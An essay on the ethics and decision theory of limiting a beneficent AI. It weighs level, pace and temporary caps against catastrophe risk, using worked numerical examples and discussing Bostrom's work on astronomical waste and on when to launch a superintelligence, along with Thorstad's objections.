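# The Opportunity Cost of Capping a Beneficent AI

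## The question and the kinds of cap

A beneficent AI is an artificial intelligence that works to make people's lives better. Suppose one could end disease and poverty, halt ageing, and then give everyone a life far better than the best anyone leads today, all while sacrificing almost nothing itself. Suppose also that its designers built it to do nothing further once everybody is healthy, secure and reasonably content.

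Critics of limiting, or capping, a beneficent AI point to what people lose by it. Defenders reply that a powerful benefactor can be wrong about what is good for people, and that a mistake on the way to a far better world might be permanent. Both may be right, in which case a designer has to weigh the loss against the risk.

Economists call the loss an *opportunity cost*, meaning the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. A choice can have an opportunity cost even if it makes nothing worse. Someone who keeps savings in a drawer for a year still has all the money but has lost the interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied the term to the whole future of humanity. He argued that every year of delay in advanced technology has an opportunity cost, because worthwhile lives that the technology could have sustained never come about. William MacAskill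 (2025), in *Better Futures*, similarly argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, since a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible. A capped AI might produce such a future, which would be reasonably pleasant but much worse than the one its designers turned down.

### Costly and costless help

Most writing on how much we owe to others concerns human beings, who give something up when they help. Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, set one of the most demanding standards by arguing that people ought to prevent bad things whenever they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. By this standard, a person in a rich country should keep giving to famine relief, perhaps until one more gift would cause the giver's own household as much suffering as it prevented abroad. The giver's sacrifice therefore limits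 how much the standard requires. The AI in the example has no such limit, because it has no household to feed and the further improvement takes almost nothing from it.

The philosopher Joe Horton devised a case in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, save one of them by sacrificing your arms, or save both by sacrificing your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, because saving the second child requires no further sacrifice. Theron Pummer discusses the case in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) and adds that you plausibly ought to save both children if you could do so without sacrificing anything, so the permission to do nothing depends on the sacrifice of your arms.

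Effort does not excuse the capped AI either, if a far better world takes it no more effort than a fairly good one. Joe Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* examines the view that morality may let people off doing the most good because of the effort it would take. In a careful version, which Richard Yetter Chappell defends, agents must do at least as much good as they could with some reasonable amount of effort, and if they choose to make more effort than that, they must do as much good as the extra effort allows. Slater thinks this too permissive, since it can excuse a terrible act whenever the far better one is slightly harder. But even this version requires the AI to choose the far better world when doing so takes no extra effort.

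The capped AI does not necessarily do wrong. Horton's children are about to die, whereas the people under the cap are doing fine, and that difference may matter as much as how much sacrifice helping requires. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds it unacceptable to relieve only part of a person's intense pain when relieving all of it would require no sacrifice. But he also holds that, if the good is something like pleasure or contentment, there is no duty to make contented people ecstatic. Singer's principle is about preventing bad things, and he expressly leaves room for the view that making others as happy as possible is good but not obligatory. Most of us also don't mind small losses that could be avoided without sacrifice. Slater mentions someone at a vending machine who buys a lemonade when a cola at the same price would have pleased them more, and it seems a little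 odd to call that morally wrong.

An AI that sacrifices nothing by helping lacks the usual excuse for stopping, but this doesn't prove that it has a duty to go on. Anyone defending the cap needs a different reason. Perhaps improvements beyond a certain point are not owed, or are not worth much. Or perhaps the attempt is dangerous, because help that goes wrong could seriously harm the people it was meant to benefit.

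### Maximizing, satisficing and three caps

An agent *maximizes* when it chooses the option with the best expected result, which is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probability. It *satisfices* when it chooses an option that is good enough even though a better one is available. The word "satisfice" comes from the economist Herbert Simon. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding one that meets their aspiration level, the threshold above which any result is good enough.

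The apartment hunter usually has a further reason to stop, which is that more viewings take more time. A maximizer who counted the cost of searching might stop at the same apartment. The capped AI is satisficing in a stricter sense, because it has already found the better option and declines it. (Some philosophers defend satisficing of this sort as a moral theory, and not merely as a way to save trouble.)

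"Good enough" is ambiguous. Hurka distinguishes an absolute reading, on which an outcome is good enough if it lies above some fixed threshold, from a comparative reading, on which it must be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. The two readings can coincide for someone with modest powers, but they differ for an enormously powerful AI, since a comfortable life by today's standards could easily exceed the threshold and still be a small fraction of what the AI could have provided.

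Designers could limit a benefactor in at least three ways:

- A *level cap* is a lasting limit on how well off the benefactor will make people.
- A *pace cap* limits how fast, or in how large steps, the benefactor improves lives. It sets no limit on the level they finally reach.
- A *temporary cap* is a level cap that the designers intend to lift, either after a set time or once some condition holds, for instance that people understand the AI well enough to trust it with more.

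A level cap restrains the AI but not necessarily the people, who might climb higher by their own efforts, depending on how the AI helps. In *Free to Optimize*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI aims for a certain person to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that the person will make $999,750 unaided, and gives them the other $250. In one sense the person earned nearly everything, but in another their work made no difference, because the AI would have covered any shortfall it foresaw, up to the full million. If the AI had instead given everyone a million dollars and left, it would have helped more, and every dollar the person then earned would have added to their total. An AI that tops people up to a level may therefore leave them less reason to strive than one that gives fixed help and withdraws, even if both stop helping at about the same level.

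The same essay contains an early hint of a pace cap. Yudkowsky would rather change people's surroundings than change people, and suggests that changes to people might go slowly, at some "eudaimonic rate" suited to a flourishing life. Kevin Kelly's *protopia*, a society that gets slightly better each year, is similar. The temporary cap is closer to *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a near-best future.

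Some restrictions on an AI are not caps in any of these senses. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, writing on interest.co.nz, proposes a "humanist superintelligence" that would be limited to breakthroughs in particular domains, such as expert-level medical diagnosis that everyone can afford. This restricts what the AI does without limiting how well people may live, and Suleyman hopes for rapid advances in living standards. A narrow AI might improve lives more slowly than a general one, but that would be a side effect of the restriction.

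### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are invented only to show how differently the three caps behave. In this example, average welfare is 50 today, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad on balance, and the AI could raise it to 500 at once. The horizon is 1,000 years, the population stays constant, and every year counts equally (no discounting). A unit is one point of average welfare for one year.

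If the leap to 500 works, it yields 500 × 1,000 = 500,000 units. A level cap at 70 yields 70,000, a loss of 430,000. A pace cap of 10 points a year takes 45 years to get from 50 to 500. The shortfall starts at 450 points and shrinks steadily to zero, so the loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 45 × 450, or about 10,100 units. A temporary cap that holds people at 70 for 20 years and then lets them go to 500 loses 20 × 430 = 8,600 units.

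Now suppose the leap carries a chance *p* of permanent ruin, with welfare at 0 for the whole 1,000 years, and the capped paths avoid it. The leap's expected value falls to (1 − *p*) × 500,000, and a cap that loses *L* units yields 500,000 − *L* for certain. The cap is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds *L* / 500,000.

| Path | Total over 1,000 years | Loss compared with a successful leap | Better than the leap if the risk of ruin exceeds |
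|---|---|---|---|
| Leap to 500 | 500,000 | none | not applicable |
| Level cap at 70 | 70,000 | 430,000 | 86% |
| Pace cap of 10 points a year | about 489,900 | about 10,100 | about 2% |
| 20-year cap at 70 | 491,400 | 8,600 | about 1.7% |

By these figures, even someone who put the risk of ruin at 30 percent would do better in expectation to take the leap than to accept the level cap, and better still with a pace cap or a temporary cap. The level cap therefore looks hard to defend if either of the others would be about as safe. Its defenders have to argue that neither would be, or that welfare above 70 is worth less than the figures imply.

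A longer horizon widens the gap between the two caps. Over 10,000 years, the level cap loses ten times as much and its break-even risk stays at 86 percent, while the pace cap loses the same 10,100 units and its break-even risk falls to about 0.2 percent. Bostrom reasons in the same way about delays to space colonization. He argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of existential catastrophe (an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its potential) by one percentage point. A slower pace cap can still lose a lot, however. Over the original horizon, a climb from 50 to 500 at one point a year takes 450 years and loses about 101,000 of the 500,000 units, which raises the break-even risk to about 20 percent.

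### What the numbers take for granted

The most basic assumption is that a life at 500 is ten times as good as a life at 50. It is hard to say what a life at 500 would contain, or whether the AI measures what people value. If the AI has the wrong target, "500" could describe a life that nobody would want on reflection. In that case, the cap has prevented a harm and caused no loss.

The sums are also linear in value, so the step from 490 to 500 is worth as much as the step from 50 to 60. If the whole climb from 70 to 500 were instead worth only as much as 30 points at the bottom of the scale, the leap would be worth 100 points a year against the level cap's 70, and the break-even risk would fall from 86 percent to 30 percent. Every threshold in the table would halve if ruin meant lasting misery, as bad as a life at 500 is good.

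The assumption that the capped paths are safe is at least as doubtful. An AI capable of the leap is still very powerful while it holds back. If the 20-year cap carried a 1 percent risk of the same ruin, the leap's risk would have to exceed about 2.7 percent, rather than 1.7 percent, for the cap to be worthwhile. A temporary cap also leaves the leap still to come, so waiting helps only if people use the time to make it safer. With a 5 percent risk of ruin today, a 20-year wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 3.3 percent or less. A pace cap has a similar problem because it eventually leads to the same end point, and small steps protect people only if they can notice a bad step and reverse it.

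The figure for the temporary cap holds only if someone lifts the cap on time. After living comfortably under it for 20 years, people may no longer want to lift it, or may no longer be able to. A one-in-ten chance that the cap becomes permanent raises its expected loss from 8,600 units to about 50,700, and its break-even risk from 1.7 percent to about 10 percent.

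## The case against a cap from future lives

The numerical example assumed a constant population and counted only the first 1,000 years. An AI without a cap might help people settle other star systems, where far more of them could live, and for far longer. The loss from a cap could then be far larger than any in the example. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* gives the best-known estimate of its size.

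### Counting the lives

Stars are now radiating energy that nobody is there to use. To estimate how many lives that energy could sustain in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, Bostrom assumes that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.

One of his estimates concerns digital people, whose minds would run on computers. A single star might power a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology, that performs 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. One star could run 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once, and the supercluster's 10¹³ stars could run 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

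Someone who doubts that a computer could be conscious can use his more cautious estimate, which assumes 10¹⁰ ordinary biological people around an average star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is still over 10¹³ lives per second of delay. Even if that estimate were a million times too high, each second would mean more than ten million fewer lives.

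The loss from this delay is lives that never begin, rather than deaths, and it is a loss only if those lives would have been worth living. Bostrom regards this as a modest assumption, because people commonly think that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide lives at least as good. A utilitarian who accepts it seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, because settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost any other act, and holding an AI back for 20 years would be a terrible waste.

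### Why safety outweighs speed

The chance that humanity never settles the stars changes the calculation, because an existential catastrophe would remove all or nearly all of the good future, while a delay would only postpone it.

Suppose the settled future would last *T* years and be equally valuable in each year. A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*T* of its value, while raising the probability that it happens by *q* gains a fraction *q* of that value. The delay is therefore worthwhile if *q* is greater than *D*/*T*. Given how long galaxies last, one billion is a conservative value for *T*. One percentage point of safety (*q* = 0.01) then justifies a delay of up to 10 million years, roughly the trade-off Bostrom recommends. If success was doubtful to begin with, a delay loses less expected value, so an even longer one is justified.

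The loss from a year's delay and the gain from a safer start both grow in proportion to the number of future lives. So only the duration matters in weighing one against the other, whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. The number of lives does matter when someone compares the far future with other things worth doing today.

The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on astronomical waste, which draws on Paul Christiano, reaches a similar result from the age of the universe. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so its resources are unlikely to be decaying by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. A decade's delay would then lose about a billionth of what is attainable. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would mean an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

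Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that a civilization would also begin with only one planet and could spread no faster than light, so it would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources it could eventually use. How well it uses them later matters far more than how much good it does at the start. In this context he calls a delay of several million years "brief".

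### Which caps this rules out

On these assumptions, a temporary cap lasting 1,000 years loses one millionth of a billion-year future. It would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by more than 0.0001 percentage points. The earlier pace cap of 10 points a year loses even less, about as much as a 22-year delay.

However, the cap has to reduce the total risk, not only the risk from the AI. An AI that provides comfort but doesn't help prevent pandemics or wars leaves those dangers in place. If they carried a risk of 0.1 percent per century, waiting 1,000 years would add about 1 percent, an expected loss 10,000 times as large as the loss from the delay itself. Anyone designing a long temporary cap should therefore worry more about what could go wrong during the wait than about the lost time. One solution might be to cap how far the AI raises welfare while letting it protect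 people from catastrophe, though that requires trusting it with a lot of power.

Waiting could make sense even if the AI is entirely trustworthy. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future people wish for. They might all agree on a wish and still choose badly, because the future that looks best to them now could be deeply flawed. If we are that uncertain about what is worth wanting, becoming wiser before making an irreversible choice has great option value.

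Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the point at which its productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible. In one variety, "plateauing", progress flattens out perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. Life under a permanent level cap could closely fit this description if people could not get past the cap by their own efforts.

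They might well get past it. Bostrom notes that the longer the period, the more likely something is to end a plateau. He suggests that a stable global regime could prevent this, perhaps with surveillance and neurochemical manipulation, and an AI that enforced its own cap could presumably do the same. A level cap that limits only what the AI gives, and leaves people free to build other machines and make their own discoveries, need not cause stagnation.

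If the AI already has mature technology but declines to use it, the capped world looks more like flawed realization, in which a civilization reaches maturity but realizes only a small part of the value it could have. One of Bostrom's examples is a future full of minds that are far less happy than they could have been. He considers such failures comparable in seriousness to extinction. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", says to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A comfortable world that can never become much better may therefore not be OK, although the term may suggest satisficing.

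This classification doesn't refute the case for level caps. Stagnation is a descriptive category, and whether a stagnant future is flawed depends on a judgement about value. If welfare has bounded value and people under the cap are already near the maximum, a civilization that stops there has not failed dismally.

The 2003 figures count additional lives, whereas a level cap limits how good each life is, so they bear on such a cap only indirectly. With the cautious estimate of 10²³ people and the welfare levels from the earlier example, the future would have 14 percent of the value it could have had at 500 if the AI held everyone at 70 but people still settled the supercluster. If the AI let people reach 500 but limited the population to 10 billion on Earth, the future would have about one ten-trillionth of that value. On the total view, a capped benefactor that allows settlement is therefore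 vastly better than an uncapped one that prevents it. The astronomical part of the loss arises only if the cap also keeps the population small, for instance because settlement would need help that the AI refuses to give.

### What the argument assumes about value

The first of Bostrom's two conditions is aggregation, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy. The second is that value does not depend on when it occurs. Hedonists can meet both conditions, as can people who care about friendship, noble character or beauty. Bostrom adds that both can be relaxed. If diversity matters, for example, each extra billion people may add less of it, but the loss is still huge as long as some other important part of the good keeps growing with the number of people.

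He also thinks the conclusion would hold even if the future were discounted somewhat. That is more plausible for the claim that delay wastes a lot than for the claim that safety is worth millions of years of delay. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the year before, an endless future is worth only about 100 years at today's rate, and one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about one year. With a discount of 0.1 percent, it justifies about ten years. Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting because they think a life matters equally whenever it is lived.

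### People who would never exist

Many people will object that nobody is worse off for not having been born, so a cap that keeps the supercluster empty harms no one who would have lived there. Philosophers use *neutrality* for the view that adding a happy person does not in itself make the world better. The objection is powerful because if adding one happy person has no value in itself, adding 10³⁸ has none either. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, remarks that neutrality may succeed even against astronomical numbers, whereas many other objections also need the estimates to be smaller.

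Bostrom himself replies by working out what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody now alive could live to see the stars settled, the world's people (six billion when he wrote) would lose an average of perhaps 40 years each to sudden extinction. That would be a terrible disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not override every other aim. He then argues that we should assign at least a 1 percent chance to advances, such as a cure for ageing, that would let some people now alive survive into that era. They might gain billions of years of life with greatly expanded capacities, and even a small chance of that could be very valuable.

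This preserves the importance of avoiding catastrophe but not the original argument's case for patience. On the total view, a 1,000-year cap loses almost none of the future's value. On the person-affecting view, it could deprive everyone now alive of their chance at a much longer life, so safety has to be weighed against speed. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in a 2026 model of when to develop superintelligence.

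Another reply does not depend on creating extra people. There will probably be people in the year 3000 whatever the designers do, and a lasting cap would make their lives less good. It seems strange to dismiss this because they are not born yet. But a strict person-affecting view has difficulty counting it as a harm because, as Bostrom explains in a note, any choice with large effects on the future also changes which people come into existence. The people under the cap would not have existed without it, so it has not made *them* worse off. Most of us would still blame a government that left poisoned land to its distant successors, which suggests that the strict view leaves something out.

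The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, offers a different basis for caring about the future. He argues that we owe some loyalty to humanity's shared projects, such as the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope for a more just society. This gives us a reason to avoid extinction without counting unborn people's losses. It is less clearly a reason to oppose a level cap, because people who are secure and content could carry on with science and art for millions of years, unless the cap stopped them from learning or building anything that might take them beyond it.

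### If the danger never ends

The trade of one percentage point for 10 million years assumes that a civilization that survives the present danger will probably last for a very long time. David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20 percent per century.

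In this model, surviving the present century yields that century plus an expected four more. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth 1 percent of five centuries, or five years. If great danger continues, there is less future to save, though people who think humanity is in such danger often take it to make safety overwhelmingly important.

Under what Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis, risk is high now but lasting safety follows. The table uses his formulas to show how much this hypothesis affects the value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point. That value is measured in years, assuming every year is equally valuable.

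| Risk of extinction | Worth of one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Negligible after this century, for a billion years | 10 million years |
| 1% in every century | 100 years |
| 20% in every century | 5 years |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% per century | about 800 years |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% per century | about 8,000 years |

Thorstad doubts that safety will arrive so soon or be so complete. If powerful technology is what makes the present dangerous, even more powerful technology could make the future worse. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that had overcome everyone on Earth would have little trouble overcoming a few colonists on Mars. In one economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the danger in this model comes from consumption, not technology,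 and that real societies may spend far less on safety than they should.

Thorstad's point about continuing risk makes long temporary caps harder to justify and does little to help the case for permanent ones. With a 20 percent risk in every century, a 20-year cap would have to reduce risk by about four percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of a few millionths of a point. A permanent level cap still loses the same share of the future, 86 percent in the earlier example, however short that future is. Thorstad also doesn't test whether permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, because his models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction.

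Thorstad also argues that estimates of future lives treat the number of people a region could hold as the number who will live there. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. If people would leave the galaxies empty even without a cap, the cap does not prevent lives there. The projection extends present trends, though, and might have little bearing on a world in which an AI had ended ageing. Thorstad acknowledges that digital populations could also grow quite differently.

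*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay posted online, replies more directly to the argument from continuing risk. It distinguishes dangers that recur for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that occur only during a transition. Superintelligent AI may kill everyone when it arrives, but if people survive its arrival, they do not necessarily face that risk again every century. A benign superintelligence might also remove the other risks permanently. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* explicitly leaves this possibility aside as too complicated for one paper. It has to be considered here, because the beneficent AI in the example might end the time of perils.

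The essay gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 percent or 50, its author answered that the figure was a subjective judgement. Even the lowest of these figures makes safety now very valuable. If there is a 5 percent chance that risk will become negligible for a billion years, a percentage point of safety now is worth roughly 500,000 years. At 0.5 percent, it is worth about 50,000. It would be worth less than the five years in Thorstad's simplest model only if the chance of lasting safety were below about one in two million.

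### Small chances of enormous value

That reply may be persuasive only because the future could contain so many lives. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes the promise, but the reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, imagines a mugger who instead exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. If expected value reasoning can lead someone to give up their wallet, perhaps we shouldn't rely on it to decide whether to cap an AI.

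Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilization could sustain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and observes that one might then rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives for certain. He concedes in a note that problems involving extremely small probabilities remain unresolved. He also presents maxipok as only a rule of thumb, since preventing catastrophe is not the only moral aim.

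Supporters of the argument can answer that the relevant chances are not tiny. A 5 percent prospect of long survival is far more likely to come true than the mugger's promise, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. The designers of a very powerful benefactor would also have a large influence on humanity's prospects. If they gave it a cap that nobody could remove, they would very likely determine how good the future could be.

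The objection is stronger against a very long temporary cap. In the billion-year calculation, reducing risk by slightly more than one in a million is enough to justify holding people back for 1,000 years. Nobody could measure so small an improvement in an AI's safety. A designer who imposed the cap to achieve it would be asking about 40 generations to live less well than they could, based on a number that might be wrong.

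## The case against a cap from people alive now

A cap could also do great harm to people who are already alive, and estimating that harm doesn't require guesses about settling other galaxies. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. If an uncapped AI could save most of them, even a short delay would be serious.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. Never launching it would act as a permanent cap on what it does for people, and delaying the launch would act as a temporary one, though Bostrom doesn't discuss caps as such.

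Bostrom prefers to compare rapid AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as some opponents do. A person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who declines a bypass still has heart disease. The operation may kill the patient at once, while going without it carries a small daily risk that adds up over time.

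### How much risk is worth taking

Suppose a person has the same chance *m* of dying every year. Their remaining life expectancy is then 1/*m* years, so a chance of 2 percent means 50 years. If each year has quality *q*, they can expect *q*/*m* units of quality-adjusted life. Let *m*₀ and *q*₀ stand for mortality and quality without superintelligence, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ for the same things after a successful launch. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it is better than never launching when

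(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀, or *x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy today at 40 years, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes a successful launch would keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the quality of life stays the same, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If the launch adds only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent, and it rises to 67 percent if life also becomes twice as good.

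The arithmetic behind the 97 percent is right, even though the figure looks absurd. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, and people have only 40 to lose. Many readers objected to the figure when Bostrom posted the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, on LessWrong, an online forum. He replied that 97 percent is the highest risk at which a launch still raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

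The figure also depends on two assumptions that forum readers questioned. One is that nothing worse than death can happen. As in the earlier example, if the bad outcome were lasting misery instead of death, the limit would halve, here to about 49 percent. The other is that everyone gets the longer life. If one person in ten got it and the rest still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77 percent. If one in a hundred got it, the limit would be about 25 percent. A beneficent AI would presumably share its medicine more widely, but the people who control it might not.

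### How long to wait

Delaying AI could make it safer, just as a patient who postpones surgery might get a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion every year, but some people die during the delay.

Let *p* be the remaining risk and *r* the rate at which it falls. A year's wait raises the chance of success by about *r* × *p*. It also means that a fraction *m*₀ of people die who would have had a 1 − *p* chance of a very long life. The others live through the extra year, which is worth *m*₁ when measured against a life of 1/*m*₁ years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when *r* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), which gives

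*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives 18.6 percent. People facing a 20 percent risk should therefore wait about eight months, and people facing a 50 percent risk should wait more than nine years. Very fast and very slow progress both shorten the wait. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 90 percent a year, it is small within two years. If it falls by 1 percent a year, waiting helps so little that it is better to launch at once. (One entry in the published table is wrong. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, it has a wait of 14 years, but the formula gives 31, as a forum reader noticed.)

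Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| What the model includes | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Also a 3% yearly discount on the future | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also a life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
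| Also a diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more patient because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries they hope to gain. A better life after launch makes them less patient, but only up to a point, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it. At the table's discount rate, a risk above about 34 percent would justify some waiting even if life afterwards were 10,000 times as good.

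The last row reflects the idea that ten more years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life grows with its length to the power of 0.74. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times, and the 97 percent limit falls to 93 percent. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Someone whose preferences followed this curve would also refuse, but they would accept if the chance of dying were slightly under 40 percent, which few real people seem likely to do. The curve probably understates how much people want to avoid dying soon.

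Even with all these adjustments, the best launch time in the bottom row comes when the chance of killing everyone is still 18 to 21 percent.

The model also seems to exaggerate how many people would die during a short wait. If people had a constant risk of death and an average of 40 years left, 2.5 percent of them would die each year, or about 200 million. About 62 million actually die each year, less than 1 percent of the population, because most people now alive will not die for decades. If *m*₀ is 0.9 percent, the formula gives a launch at a risk of about 7 percent instead of 19 percent, after a wait of nearly ten years instead of eight months. Deaths among people alive now are a strong reason not to wait for generations, but a weaker reason not to wait a few years than Bostrom's tables suggest.

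### Who can afford to wait

Individuals differ widely from the average. If the risk of launching falls by 10 percent a year, then under the formula, someone old or ill with a 10 percent chance of dying each year has a reason to want the launch as soon as that risk is below 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the mortality rate that a successful launch would offer, so they gain no safety from hurrying.

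Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds. He finds that the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in remaining years of life between rich and poor countries but do not close it. Many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but many young people would want an earlier one for their parents, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

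Priority to the worse off could favour the young instead if a life of normal length is all that anyone needs. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view: dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer than that is not significantly better. A launch would then offer less, since much of its benefit was extra centuries of life, and the young would risk losing years that the old have already had. The best launch date would therefore be significantly later.

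Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the pain, failing abilities and loneliness that usually come with it. Many people may not want another decade of those. But if they were healthy and strong again and had their friends with them, it is hard to see why their years would stop being valuable just because they had already lived seventy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

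These answers are good evidence that people value their eighties, even in hospital, but weak evidence about how much anyone would value their seven-hundredth year. However, the argument against a cap doesn't require every year to be equally valuable. If each year beyond the first 40 were worth only a twentieth as much, launching at a risk of up to 63 percent would still be better than never launching.

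### Pausing at the last moment

Researchers will probably not make safety progress at a constant rate. Before a superintelligence exists, they have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in their research. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for another year, at 5 or 10 percent for five years after that, and at only 2 percent a year from then on.

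The best time to pause is therefore after building the system and before deploying it widely. In one of his scenarios, where the system already exists and carries a 20 percent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is how long the two fast stages last. In many scenarios, he also finds it worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety gains sooner.

He also models a launch that depends on test results instead of a date. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20 percent risk fails a test only one time in five, but they still help. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another they shorten the wait by two years but slightly raise the risk. This is a reason to tie the end of a temporary cap to evidence rather than a date, if the people in charge are willing to act on it.

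Bostrom does not conclude that every pause is good. A badly designed one could push the work towards less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or it could become permanent.

### If a limited AI cut mortality first

So far we have assumed that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch, but a capped AI could lower that rate. The one in the original example keeps everybody healthy and secure. If it also halts ageing, people already have most of the extra years that Bostrom hopes for, and removing the cap would improve their lives without making them much longer.

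His equations show how much this matters. Suppose that removing the cap would double the quality of life, that doing so now has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Without discounting, people who still die at the rate he assumes for today should wait about six months, when the risk will be 19 percent. People whose mortality has already fallen to 1 in 1,400 a year should wait about 39 years, when the risk will be 0.3 percent. About 3 percent of them would die in that time, compared with more than 60 percent at the higher mortality. Even if removing the cap would make life seven times as good, as in the earlier step from 70 to 500, the people with lower mortality should wait about 34 years.

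Discounting weakens this effect, because impatient people want the better life soon. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best wait in the first case rises from zero to about five years. The more elaborate model, in which most safety gains come early, gives similar results. The figures below are for a system that already exists and whose risk falls by 5 percent a year after the two fast stages.

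| Initial risk | Today's mortality, 3% discount | Mortality already cut, 3% discount | Mortality already cut, 1.5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

Bostrom says the pauses at 3 percent become longer, "but not dramatically so". This is a fair description for low risks but less so for high ones. Part of the increase in the last column comes from the lower discount rate rather than the lower mortality.

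Waiting may become sensible even before people receive the medicine. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might prefer to launch the AI in 50 years, when it would be much safer. About as many of them would die during that wait as would die now during a wait of less than ten years.

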